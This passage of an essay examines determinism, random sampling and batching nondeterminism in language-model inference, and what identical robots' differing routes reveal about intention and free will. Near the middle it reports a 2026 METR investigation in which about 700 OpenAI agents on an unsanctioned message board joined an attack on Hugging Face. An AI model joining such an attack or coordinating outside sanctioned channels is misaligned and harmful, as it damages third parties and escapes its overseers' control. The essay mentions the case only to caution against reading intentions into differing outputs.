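Only the first of these is indeterministic. David Bohm showed in 1952 that his theory makes the same predictions as the standard one if the particles' starting positions have the right statistical spread, so no test on the robots could distinguish the two. Collapse theorists have traditionally not said exactly what counts as a measurement, and the philosopher David Wallace argues that Bohm's theory does not yet offer an alternative to the quantum field theories of current particle physics. If the supervisor asked whether B could have gone north from exactly the same start, a collapse theorist would say yes, a follower of Bohm would say no, and a believer in many worlds would say that in one branch it did.

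### Norton's dome

Many people assume that Newton's older physics, at least, is deterministic. The philosopher of science John Norton, in *The Dome*, gives a counterexample that needs only a ball and a smooth hill. The ball is a point of unit mass and slides without friction. At a distance r from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has fallen by a height

h = (2/3g) r^(3/2),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The force that pulls the ball down the slope is then √r, and Newton's second law gives its acceleration, r″:

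r″ = √r.

Place the ball at rest exactly at the top, where r and the force are both 0. One solution is that it stays there for ever. But for any time T, the ball can also stay at the top until T and then move so that

r = (t − T)⁴/144.

Differentiating twice confirms this. The acceleration is (t − T)²/12, which is the square root of (t − T)⁴/144. So Newton's laws would allow the ball to rest for a day or a century and then slide off in any direction.

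At T, the force on the ball and its acceleration are both still zero, as Newton's first law requires. At any moment after T, the ball has already been moving, so there is no first moment of motion whose cause we could look for. Newton's laws do not even give probabilities for the different values of T.

Norton makes this easier to accept by imagining the motion in reverse. If someone at the rim pushes the ball uphill at just the right speed, it comes to a halt at the top. Newton's laws also allow the reverse of this motion, in which the ball sits still at the top and then slides off. The argument depends on the dome's shape. On a hemisphere, a ball pushed at just the right speed would keep approaching the top without ever reaching it, so the reversed motion includes no period of rest.

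In *Indeterminism, Asymptotic Reasoning, and Time Irreversibility in Classical Physics* (2007), Alexandre Korolev objects that the dome example violates a Lipschitz condition, which guarantees that an equation has only one solution for each starting state. To meet the condition, the force would have to grow no faster than some fixed multiple of r, the distance from the top. On the dome, the force at r = 0.0001 is 0.01, or 100 times the distance, and the multiple increases without limit as r shrinks. Norton replies in a later paper, also called *The Dome* (2008), that the condition is sufficient for a unique solution but not necessary, so making it a law might exclude systems that nobody objects to.

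Other critics call the dome unphysical. Its curvature is infinite at the top, and the ball would stay put on any dome with finite curvature there. An elastic surface would lose the required shape under the ball's weight. Discover's *On Determinism* adds that such solutions are hard to find and do not survive small disturbances. Norton accepts that nobody could build the dome, since quantum mechanics rules out placing a ball exactly at the top and exactly at rest. He replies that he is asking what Newton's theory implies, and that textbooks already use point masses and perfectly sharp table edges.

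The dispute is partly about what counts as Newton's theory. Fletcher (2010), in *What Counts as a Newtonian System?*, finds that different versions of classical mechanics suit different purposes. Van Strien (2014), in *The Norton Dome and the Nineteenth Century Foundations of Determinism*, argues that nineteenth-century determinism was mainly an assumption that people brought to physics, so examples like this one would not necessarily have upset it. Norton seems to be right that Newton's three laws alone do not guarantee determinism. But this does not help explain B's turn, because no part of a real robot balances perfectly on a point of infinite curvature.

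### Why a computer usually repeats itself

Even if the world is indeterministic, a computer can do the same thing every time, because engineers design its circuits so that small disturbances don't change the result. In one common standard, a component must output less than 0.4 volts for a 0 and more than 2.4 volts for a 1. The next component reads anything below 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything above 2 volts as a 1. If interference reduces a signal from 2.4 to 2.1 volts, the next component still reads it as a 1 and passes on a clean signal, so the error doesn't grow as it does on the billiard table.

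A complete description of every electron in A is a microstate. The pattern of 0s and 1s is a macrostate, which a vast number of microstates share. Write m(x) for the macrostate of a microstate x. A digital circuit works properly if, for the same input,

m(x) = m(y) implies m(F(x)) = m(F(y)).

The next pattern of 0s and 1s then depends only on the present pattern and the input. Random quantum events may make F inexact, but this does not matter as long as they never push a voltage across the gap between 0 and 1.

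The same input can sometimes give different outputs because a physical fault changes a stored value. Suppose a robot's planner scores the north aisle at 2 and the south aisle at 1, which it stores as 0001. If a cosmic ray flips the first digit, the south aisle's score becomes 1001, which is 9, and the robot goes south instead of north. Many computers store extra digits to detect and correct such errors, but no design catches all of them. A worn-out chip can cause similar errors without any outside interference.

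Even if physics is deterministic, a program can give different outputs for the same input. If two messages reach A at almost the same time and the program acts on whichever arrives first, a difference of a billionth of a second can change what the program does. A description of A in terms of 0s and 1s, with the two messages as input, leaves out that difference in timing.

Wyard claims in *Digital Computers will Always be Machines* that digital machines are fully deterministic and that everything they do is "reliably traceable, after the fact, to some external source". This is nearly right for a program running on sound hardware, if "external source" includes the programmer and every signal the machine receives. It is wrong about the worn-out chip, which is a cause inside the machine. Wyard also underestimates how hard the tracing can be. An engineer who did not record when the two messages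 arrived may never find out why A acted on one of them.

### Dice, seeds and sampling

Engineers sometimes deliberately build variation into machines. In his 1950 paper, Turing described a digital computer with a random element, whose instructions might include throwing a die and storing the result. He noted that some people credited such machines with free will, though he would not use the phrase himself. He added that one cannot normally tell by watching a machine whether it has a random element, because a machine without one can get a similar effect from the digits of π. Suppose a robot goes north when the next digit after the decimal point is even and south when it is odd. The digits 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 send it south, north, south, south, south, north, and a supervisor who did not know the rule would see no pattern.

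Most programs that need random numbers do something similar. They start from a seed and calculate each number from the one before. A toy version uses the rule

xₙ₊₁ = the remainder when 5xₙ + 3 is divided by 16,

and divides each result by 16 to get a number between 0 and 1. The seed 2 gives 13, 4, 7 and so on, or 0.8125, 0.25, 0.4375. Anyone who starts with 2 gets the same sequence.

Language models use such numbers for sampling. The model first gives each possible token a score, z, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

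p(token) = exp(z/T) / the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens.

T is called the temperature, though it has nothing to do with heat. Suppose the only possible tokens are "north", with a score of 2, and "south", with a score of 1. When T is 1, "north" has a probability of 0.73. This rises to 0.88 when T is 0.5 and falls to 0.62 when T is 2. When T is set to 0, programs normally skip sampling and take the token with the highest score.

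When the program samples with T at 1, it outputs "north" if its random number is below 0.73 and "south" otherwise. Suppose that both robots start with the seed 2, but A has already used the first number to choose the wording of a greeting. A then uses the second number, 0.25, to choose its route and goes north. B uses the first number, 0.8125, and goes south. The robots have the same program, seed and scores for the two aisles, but they are at different points in the sequence that the seed determines.

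If A and B had also reached the same place in the sequence, they would have chosen the same aisle. Hydari and Iqbal show why. Two copies of a model with the same stored values and the same text compute the same probabilities. If their random-number generators are also in the same state, they draw the same number and add the same token. Their texts and generators then still match, so every later token matches too. Hydari and Iqbal supply a short program that demonstrates this with two copies of GPT-2, an old and fairly small OpenAI model.

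When the generators do not match, a small difference can have large effects. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a few tokens determine whether a customer-service program looks up an order or refers a refund dispute to someone else. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that such variation amounts to choice. Whether the variation is repeatable is a separate question.

### The order of addition

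Fixing the seed and the temperature does not always produce the same output, because computers round numbers. Double precision, a common format, keeps about 16 significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added.

| Calculation | After the first step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 0 |
| (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 | 0 | 1 |

At this size the format can represent only every second whole number, so the computer rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶, losing the 1. Both calculations are deterministic, and in exact arithmetic both would give 1.

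For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers 10,000 times in random orders. The exact total is zero, but the company got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero. Such errors rarely matter, but a language model calculates its scores for possible next words from enormous numbers of additions. If "north" and "south" are almost tied, a difference in a late decimal place can reverse their ranking, and the model then continues from a different word.

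### One question asked a thousand times

Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The temperature was set to 0, which turns off random sampling, so every answer should have been the same. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Each answer then continued from its own wording, and more differences appeared later.

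Thinking Machines Lab found that when a language model gives different outputs for the same input, the cause is not the timing of the cores in the graphics chips, or GPUs, it runs on. Many engineers had blamed this timing because a GPU's many cores work at once, and if each core adds its result to a total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition can change from run to run. But the calculation that produces a token normally contains no additions that depend on which core finishes first, and multiplying the same two tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time.

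The cause was batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together to save time. When the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then combines the parts. This changes how the numbers are grouped, which changes the rounding. The answer to a question about Feynman can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

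In the notation above, the server has its F and G, and it always gives the same outputs for the same complete set of requests. Each user knows only her own request, which is one part of i, so the answers seem to vary at random.

The company then rewrote the relevant calculations so that they added numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved version.

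*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs can change a model's answers, as batching can. It found that the effect was especially strong in models that write out long reasoning before answering, because an early rounding difference can change the reasoning that follows.

Work in 2026 has mostly been about making repeatability more efficient. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which only one of the 11 requests a server was handling needed a repeatable answer. The calculations used to make that answer repeatable slowed down the whole batch, and output fell by 56 per cent to about 415 tokens a second. The paper proposes producing tokens normally, checking those that must be repeatable, and going back if the check fails.

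*CoRun* (2026) instead pads the calculations so that their shape does not depend on other requests. In a test with three models, each of 32 prompts gave the same tokens alone as in a batch of 32, with sampling on and the seed fixed. The answers were at most 8 tokens long, so matching text alone would be weak evidence, since the Feynman answers diverged only at the 103rd token. But the probabilities of the chosen tokens also matched exactly, so they hid no rounding differences that might have changed a later word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also compares probabilities rather than finished text, because they can reveal variation that has not yet changed any word.

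*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from such results that exact repeatability is a "tractable engineering problem" rather than a fundamental limit. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference as undesirable and treats variation as essential to artificial cognition. An engineer can partly agree, because if the robots will sample at work, one repeatable run shows her only one of the things they might do. But she needs repeatable runs to find out why B went south on a particular day.

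### Rerunning the robot

An engineer who wants to trace the cause of B's turn can proceed as follows, if someone has kept adequate records.

1. *Restore the state.* She loads a copy of B's memory from just before the instruction arrived, and plays back the recorded camera images and messages with their original timing. A drive through the live warehouse would be a new input.
2. *Fix the seed.* She also restores B's place in the sequence of random numbers. If B has a physical source of randomness, she substitutes the values it produced that day.
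3. *Fix the order of arithmetic.* She uses the same type of chip and the same version of the software, with calculations that add in the same order for every size of batch.
4. *Fix the load.* She runs the same background programs as before and, if B's model runs on a shared server, sends the server the same other requests.
5. *Rerun, then release one condition at a time.* If B goes south on every run, she lets the load vary while holding everything else fixed, then the seed, and so on.

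If B sometimes goes north when only the load varies, the load can affect its route. If B still goes south whatever she varies in steps 2 to 4, the explanation is probably in its memory or in what its cameras recorded. She can then load A's map into B to see whether B goes north.

She may need a lot of runs. If a difference appears with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in n runs is

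(1 − p)ⁿ.

Of every 1,000 answers, 8 continued with "New York City". At that rate, she would miss the difference 85 per cent of the time if she did 20 runs, and she would need about 373 runs to reduce that risk to 5 per cent.

If B's route still varies after the engineer has fixed everything on the list, she has probably overlooked something, such as a clock reading or a failing chip. The procedure can also distinguish a robot that follows the digits of π from one that throws a die, which Turing thought an observer could not normally do. With its memory restored, the first robot will choose the same aisle again, while the second may not. But the engineer can't put every particle of the die back where it was, so she still wouldn't know whether the earlier throw could have landed differently.

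## When different outputs show different intentions

Even if the engineer learns from her reruns what caused B to go south, the supervisor may still ask whether B *meant* to go south. B might have gone north with A if its lens had been clean or its random number different, and it isn't obvious whether B intended to take an aisle it took because of a random number.

### Same or different intentions, same or different acts

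Two robots may or may not share an intention, and they may or may not act alike.

| | Both go north | A goes north and B goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Same intention | Both are set on the north aisle | Both are set on the north aisle, but dust on B's lens hides the turning |
| Different intentions | A is set on reaching the charger, and B on avoiding the rough floor in the south aisle | A is set on the north aisle and B on the south aisle |

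Two robots with the same intention can also act differently without any error. If both intend only to get a box to the bay, and the aisles have equal scores, a random number may determine which way each robot turns.

Different intentions are easy to overlook when both robots go north. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* discusses a human case, adapted from the philosopher Carl Ginet. A woman has left her glasses in a room where a friend is asleep. She wants the glasses, but she also wants to wake him for company, although she knows he needs the sleep. She goes in expecting to do both. Ginet thinks she goes in for the glasses if she remembers wanting them and intends to satisfy that desire by going in. His critics reply that if only the desire for company caused her to go in, she did not go in for the glasses, even if she thought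 she did. An engineer who agrees with the critics would find out which records A's and B's planners used, or put a charger in the south aisle and see which robot changes its route.

Even if A intends to go north and B intends to go south, both still intend to get a box to the bay and differ only in how they mean to do it. So the supervisor may be right that B meant to go the other way, but it would be misleading to add that B was trying to do a different job.

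### Reruns, closed aisles and altered records

The engineer cannot tell these cases apart from one pair of routes. She can test B further by restoring its memory and running it again, closing an aisle, or altering one of its records. The results she should expect depend on what B intended when it turned south.

| What B was set on | Rerun with new random numbers | Close the south aisle as B reaches it | Alter the stored route |
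|---|---|---|---|
| North, but it missed the turning | B misses the turning until someone cleans the lens | B goes back to look for the north aisle, where it has reserved a lift | The stored route already reads "north" |
| Only reaching the bay | B goes north on some runs and south on others | B takes the north aisle and has no plan to cancel | B has no stored aisle to alter |
| South | B may go south every time, or only sometimes | B looks for a way through, or cancels the south lift and makes a new plan | Changing the route to "north" sends B north |

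Reruns are good for finding slips but less good for distinguishing a robot that intended to take the south aisle from one that intended only to reach the bay. A robot may use a random number to choose which aisle to commit to, so its route can vary between reruns even if it intends to take a particular aisle each time. The closed aisle is a more useful test, provided the engineer checks what else B does, because a robot with no plans will also turn round at a closed door but won't cancel a lift.

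List proposes two conditions for an agent's intention to control its act. The agent must be one that would not have acted without the intention, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. For example, a committee member's intention to vote yes controls her raising her arm if she would not have raised it otherwise, and would still have raised it had she been sitting in a different chair. The engineer can check both conditions by deleting the entry "south" to see whether B stops going south, then restoring it and varying the battery level and processor temperature to see whether B still goes south. If B turns south whenever its processor is hot, whatever its stored route, the entry did not control the turn.

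### How often copies part by chance

Suppose each robot takes the north aisle with probability 0.7, and their random numbers are independent. Both go north in 49 per cent of runs and both go south in 9 per cent. They part in the rest:

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

Each copy goes south in 30 per cent of runs, so two copies with the same map, goals and scores but independent seeds take different aisles 42 per cent of the time. If they share a seed and receive the same input throughout, each still goes south equally often, but they always take the same aisle.

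The robots going different ways once is therefore weak evidence that they believed or wanted different things beforehand. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B has a record of a pallet in the north aisle, which would make it go south 90 per cent of the time. The probability that A goes north and B goes south is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if B has no such record and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 if it has one. This result is three times as likely with the record, so seeing it raises the odds that B has the record from 1:9 to 3:9, or from 10 to 25 per cent. If she reruns B three times with new random numbers and it goes south every time, each run triples the odds again, and the probability reaches 90 per cent. She wouldn't need to do this with a planner whose map she can inspect, but it would help with a language model whose stored values she cannot read.

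Copies also become less alike over time. If the robots make a series of such choices with independent random numbers, the chance that all n choices match is 0.58ⁿ, which is about 7 per cent for five choices and 0.4 per cent for ten. Once they take different aisles, they also receive different input. B may meet a forklift that A never sees, record it, and score the next day's routes differently. Sharing a seed does not prevent this, because the forklift may make B use an extra random number, after which the two robots use different numbers for the same choice. Within days, a difference that began by chance may become a difference in what the robots believe and plan.

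A judge comparing the outputs of real systems should check whether their inputs matched before she reads anything into a difference. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in July 2026 about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents using an unsanctioned message board joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This doesn't show that some 500 copies decided against it, because the agents ran on two different models, had many different tasks, started at different times and read different messages. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in, so many of the others may never have faced the choice.

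### Whether the random number comes before the commitment

A robot can use a random number at different points. In one design, the planner scores the aisles, draws a number and adds the winning aisle to its list of commitments. By Bratman's standard, the robot now intends to take that aisle, and the random number helped to form the intention. Similarly, a family that tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants and then books a table intends to eat there, even though the choice was random. In this design, two copies that draw different numbers end up with different intentions, even if they believed and wanted the same things until then.

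In another design, the robot commits itself only to reaching the bay, and its steering program draws a random number at the junction to choose a direction. If A turns north and B turns south, they are carrying out the same intention in different ways, like two walkers who pass a puddle on different sides.

Both designs could produce 70 trips north and 30 south in 100 reruns. To find out which one B has, the engineer should look at what B does between the draw and the turn. If B reserves the south lift while it is still at the far end of the warehouse, it committed to going south before it reached the junction.

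A random number can also make a machine act against a commitment. Engineers sometimes program a learning robot to occasionally turn at random, so that it discovers routes it would otherwise never try. If B had committed to the north aisle and reserved the north lift, but such a routine then turned it south, the turn was more like a slip than a choice.

This is harder to determine for a language model, because it draws a random number for nearly every token. Suppose B's model has output "I'll take the" and the next token will be "north" or "south". If its internal states have already settled on north, as Claude's had on a rhyme, then drawing "south" contradicts the plan. If nothing is settled, the word may create the plan. The engineer could insert "south" and see whether the model corrects itself or starts giving reasons for going south. But a model that goes along with the word may have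 had a plan and dropped it, so she would also need to examine the internal states that came before the word.

### Van Inwagen's replayed decision

Many philosophers doubt that a choice can be the agent's own if chance decided it. Van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, describes free will as the ability to take more than one fork in the road of time. If Jane is deciding whether to confess everything or go on deceiving someone, she has free will on this occasion if she is able to do either. Compatibilists think both options can be open to her even if the past and the laws of nature allow only one, and incompatibilists think they cannot (University of Notre Dame, 2009). Incompatibilists who believe in free will must therefore hold that some choices are undetermined, a position called libertarianism (unrelated to the political view).

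Van Inwagen is an incompatibilist, but he has also argued that indeterminism does not seem to help. In his example, Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth. The argument, in a version set out by the University of Notre Dame, goes roughly like this:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, her state and the state of the whole universe just beforehand allow her to lie or to tell the truth.
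2. So if God returned the universe to that moment thousands of times, she would sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth.
3. Anyone about to watch replay number 5,087 would have to regard the result as random.
4. The original choice was no different from a replay, so its result was random too.
5. A random result is not up to Alice.

In a passage quoted in *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, van Inwagen imagines that after about a hundred replays Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times, and that after 1,001 she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. He thinks that as the numbers grow, we will become convinced that the next result is a matter of chance. He later told a similar story about a woman called Marie, with a figure of 30 per cent.

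Pruss (2022) lists two other possible results of the replays. Alice might do the same thing every time, or the proportion of lies might keep changing without settling. The first result would make us suspect that something had determined her choice after all. The second would mean that her choice had no stable probability, but it is hard to see how this would give her more control over it.

Reruns of robot B with new random numbers look very much like Alice's replays. This is awkward for libertarians, because nobody thinks B's random-number generator gives it free will. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, argues that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish the undetermined acts they regard as free from openly randomised results.

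Philosophers' luck objection raises the same worry without replays. Suppose someone decides to steal, but until that moment there was a chance that he would not. Then there could be a world exactly like ours up to that moment in which he decides against it. Nothing about him beforehand explains the difference between the two decisions, so the difference seems to be luck, and he cannot be responsible for it.

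One reply is that he had reasons for each decision. His desire for money made stealing more likely and helped to cause it, and if he had decided not to steal, his desire to act rightly would have done the same for that decision. This explains why each decision would have made sense, but I don't think it fully explains why he made one *rather than* the other, since he had both desires either way. (B has the same difficulty: its scores explain why it might go south, but A had the same scores and went north.)

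The luck objection, though, is about freedom and responsibility, not intention. If Alice lies, she intends to lie, even if it was a matter of luck that she lied. So the objection gives the supervisor no reason to deny that B intended to go south, but it would matter if she wanted to blame B for going there.

### Attempts to make an undetermined choice the agent's own

The American philosopher Robert Kane has tried to show that an undetermined choice can still belong to the person who makes it. He considers a person torn between what she thinks she ought to do and what tempts her. She tries to resist the temptation, and whether she will succeed is undetermined. Kane compares this to a particle that may or may not get through a barrier. Whichever way she chooses, she has her own reason for the choice and nobody forces her. Kane thinks that such choices form a person's character, and that she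 can then be responsible for later acts that her character determines.

In reply to the luck objection, Kane imagines a man who hits a glass tabletop to shatter it. If the glass breaks, he may well be responsible even though the outcome was undetermined, because he was trying to break it. This reasoning covers someone who tries to resist temptation and succeeds, but not someone who tries and gives in. Kane therefore suggests that a person facing temptation makes two efforts at once, one towards each choice, so that she succeeds in something she was trying to do whichever choice she makes.

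Critics object that it seems irrational to try to make two choices one knows are incompatible. They also point out that the man broke the table freely only if his *effort* was free, so Kane needs to explain what makes an effort free. Kane appeals to the person's earlier free choices, which shaped her motives, but this cannot explain her first free choice. The philosopher Alfred Mele answers a similar difficulty by noting that people make their first free choices as small children, when they have only slight responsibility. A boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy surely deserves a little credit, even if there was a chance he would take it.

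A robot with something like Kane's two efforts would be easy to build. One part of its planner works out how to go north while another works out how to go south, and a radioactive source affects which finishes first. Whichever does, the robot carries out a plan it was working on. Few people would think that this alone gave it free will. Kane could reply that the robot has no moral conflict and no character to form, but then free will seems to depend mostly on the conflict and the character, and rather little on the indeterminism.

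Mele has also described a view on which chance comes earlier, in deliberation. It may be undetermined which of someone's beliefs come to mind, but those that do then determine her judgement, her decision and her act. He thinks this would hardly reduce her control, because people do not control which of these beliefs occur to them even if determinism is true. Many incompatibilists would not be satisfied, since events that were not up to her would still determine her decision. The view is still a helpful model for the warehouse. Suppose each robot has time to consult only three of its records and picks them at random. If B happens to consult the one about a spill in the north aisle and A does not, then B goes south *because of the spill*. The two robots had identical memories, but B's intention to go south rests on a reason that, by chance, only B considered.

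Other libertarians say that the agent herself, not just events inside her, causes her choice. If Leo is deciding whether to lie, his reasons make each decision possible, but neither will happen unless Leo causes it. Critics reply that the luck objection still applies, because Leo could have caused the other decision in exactly the same circumstances. Defenders answer that the difference lies in how Leo uses his free will, not in luck. They may be right, but the engineer would have no way to detect this, because B's log would be the same whether B itself or only events inside B had caused the turn. Some philosophers now hold that *every* object causes things in this way, including electrons and oak trees. If so, robots do too, and a free agent may differ from an electron in that the agent acts for a purpose.

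We have little evidence about whether human brains contain the kind of indeterminism these theories require, at the points where they require it. We know much more about robots, because engineers decide where to put the random numbers.

### Compatibilism and whether sampling is choosing

Compatibilists don't need any of this, because they think a choice can be free even if earlier causes fixed it. List cites a recent survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Some of them hold that a free agent need not have been able to do anything else. Dennett gave the example of Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church and supposedly said he could do no other. Dennett thought the act was still Luther's own. List replies that Luther *could* have renounced his views, but only by abandoning his values, which he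 was not prepared to do.

A compatibilist will also reject the common argument, made by Wyard, that digital computers have no capacity for agency because they are deterministic. If compatibilism is true, determinism alone doesn't rule out agency. Agency depends on how the behaviour came about, and in particular on whether the machine's own reasons produced it. A compatibilist will therefore care less about whether B used a random number than about what determined the probabilities. If B is more likely to go south when a pallet blocks the north aisle than when the pallet is gone, B is at least sensitive to something that counts in favour of going south.

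Keshet argues that this sort of sensitivity is not enough in a language model:

1. Only an agent that can make commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To make commitments, an agent must have original intentionality and be able to regard its acts as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither original intentionality nor the ability to regard their acts as their own.
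5. So they are not morally responsible for anything.

Keshet argues that a model's ability to give different answers to the same prompt through sampling does not show that it chooses, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". This seems right. If B's model gives "north" a probability of 0.7 and the program draws a number, the draw is no more a choice than the family's coin toss is. But the family did choose to toss the coin and to abide by the result, so there can be a choice before or after a random event that is not itself a choice. Turning sampling off would not satisfy Keshet either, because the model would still lack what the second premise requires. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise.

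Keshet considers four objections. Followers of Dennett may say that a model is an agent if it is useful to treat it as one. Keshet replies that this tells us how to predict the model, not whether its beliefs mean anything to it. Functionalists may say that the right internal organisation is enough. Keshet replies that matching inputs to outputs does not show that a model owns its outputs as commitments. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. Keshet accepts the compatibilist view that free will may not need indeterminism, but says that an agent must respond to reasons, whereas statistical correlations govern what a model does. The fourth objection is that models can produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model might state in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking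 them in another, without regarding either statement as binding.

Keshet's reply to compatibilists is too quick. Electrochemical signals govern what people do, and people still respond to reasons, so an accurate statistical description of a mechanism does not by itself rule out reasons. Keshet also says that engineers don't use sampling in training. This is true of pre-training, but in post-training they now often have a model generate answers, which are then scored and used to adjust its stored values. Claude disowned the word "bread" partly because of its earlier internal state, which is some evidence against the claim that no self-reference is involved, though disowning a word is far from making a promise. The example of promises is stronger. If B's model outputs "I'll take the north aisle" and the dispatcher relies on this, it matters a great deal whether, an hour later, B will treat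 the sentence as a reason to go north.

### Choices in a deterministic machine

List thinks a machine can have real alternatives even if its program is deterministic. In his account, a system has free will if it acts on beliefs and goals, has more than one course of action open to it, and controls what it does through its intentions. The second condition seems to be the difficult one for a deterministic machine to meet.

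List's answer is that what is possible depends on how finely we describe the system. Suppose a robot can be in either of two microstates, a and b. They share a macrostate, M, which includes everything the robot believes and wants and the options it is considering. The only difference is that the next number in its random sequence is 0.25 in a and 0.8125 in b, and the robot goes north if the number is below 0.7. With m for the macrostate, as before, G for the aisle that follows, and the same input throughout,

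m(a) = m(b) = M,

G(a) = north,

G(b) = south.

In state a, the robot can only go north, and in state b, it can only go south. Given only M, it can go either way. So the robot is deterministic when we describe it in full but indeterministic when we describe it as an agent. If it is in state a on 70 per cent of the occasions when it is in M, it has a 70 per cent chance of going north given M, even though its mechanism involves no chance.

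In the same model, if A is in a and B is in b, they are duplicates in macrostate but choose different aisles. If both are in a, they are duplicates in microstate, and with the same input both must go north. Both results are consistent with the reliability of digital circuits, because M leaves out some of the 0s and 1s, including those that store the random number.

This may make alternatives too easy to come by. A coin described only as being in the air could land either way, but it has no choice. List therefore counts alternatives only at the level of agency, and only if explaining the system as an agent that makes choices is clearly better than any other explanation. He denies free will to thermostats and simple chess computers, because a chess computer can be described equally well as a device that gives a fixed move for each position. By this standard, A's original planner probably has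 no free will either, since an engineer can predict its route from the scores. A robot run by a language model might have some, if no simpler explanation of its behaviour is workable.

List thinks a system can be predictable and still make choices. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order something else in a restaurant, but he still chooses his drink. Similarly, two copies with the same seed never diverge, but this does not prove that they make no choices. List also separates free will from moral responsibility, which he thinks requires an ability, largely absent in other animals, to think about moral matters. He and Keshet could therefore agree that B is not to blame for taking the south aisle while disagreeing about whether it was free to take the other one.

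A more serious worry is that the luck objection arises again at the level of agency. In the model, A and B have the same beliefs, goals and options, so nothing about them *as agents* explains why A went north and B south. The difference is explained by a number that neither robot has any attitude towards. List's condition on control doesn't remove the worry, because it requires the robot's intention to control its movement but sets no requirement on what controls the intention. He also supports his view by noting that people usually want to know why an agent did one thing rather than another, but the robot's reasons don't explain that here.

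Much depends on how a and b differ. In this example the difference was a random number, but an engineer who looks more closely at a real pair of robots might find that B had a record of a spill in the north aisle. Then A and B were never in the same macrostate, because B believed something that A did not, and B had its own reason for going south.
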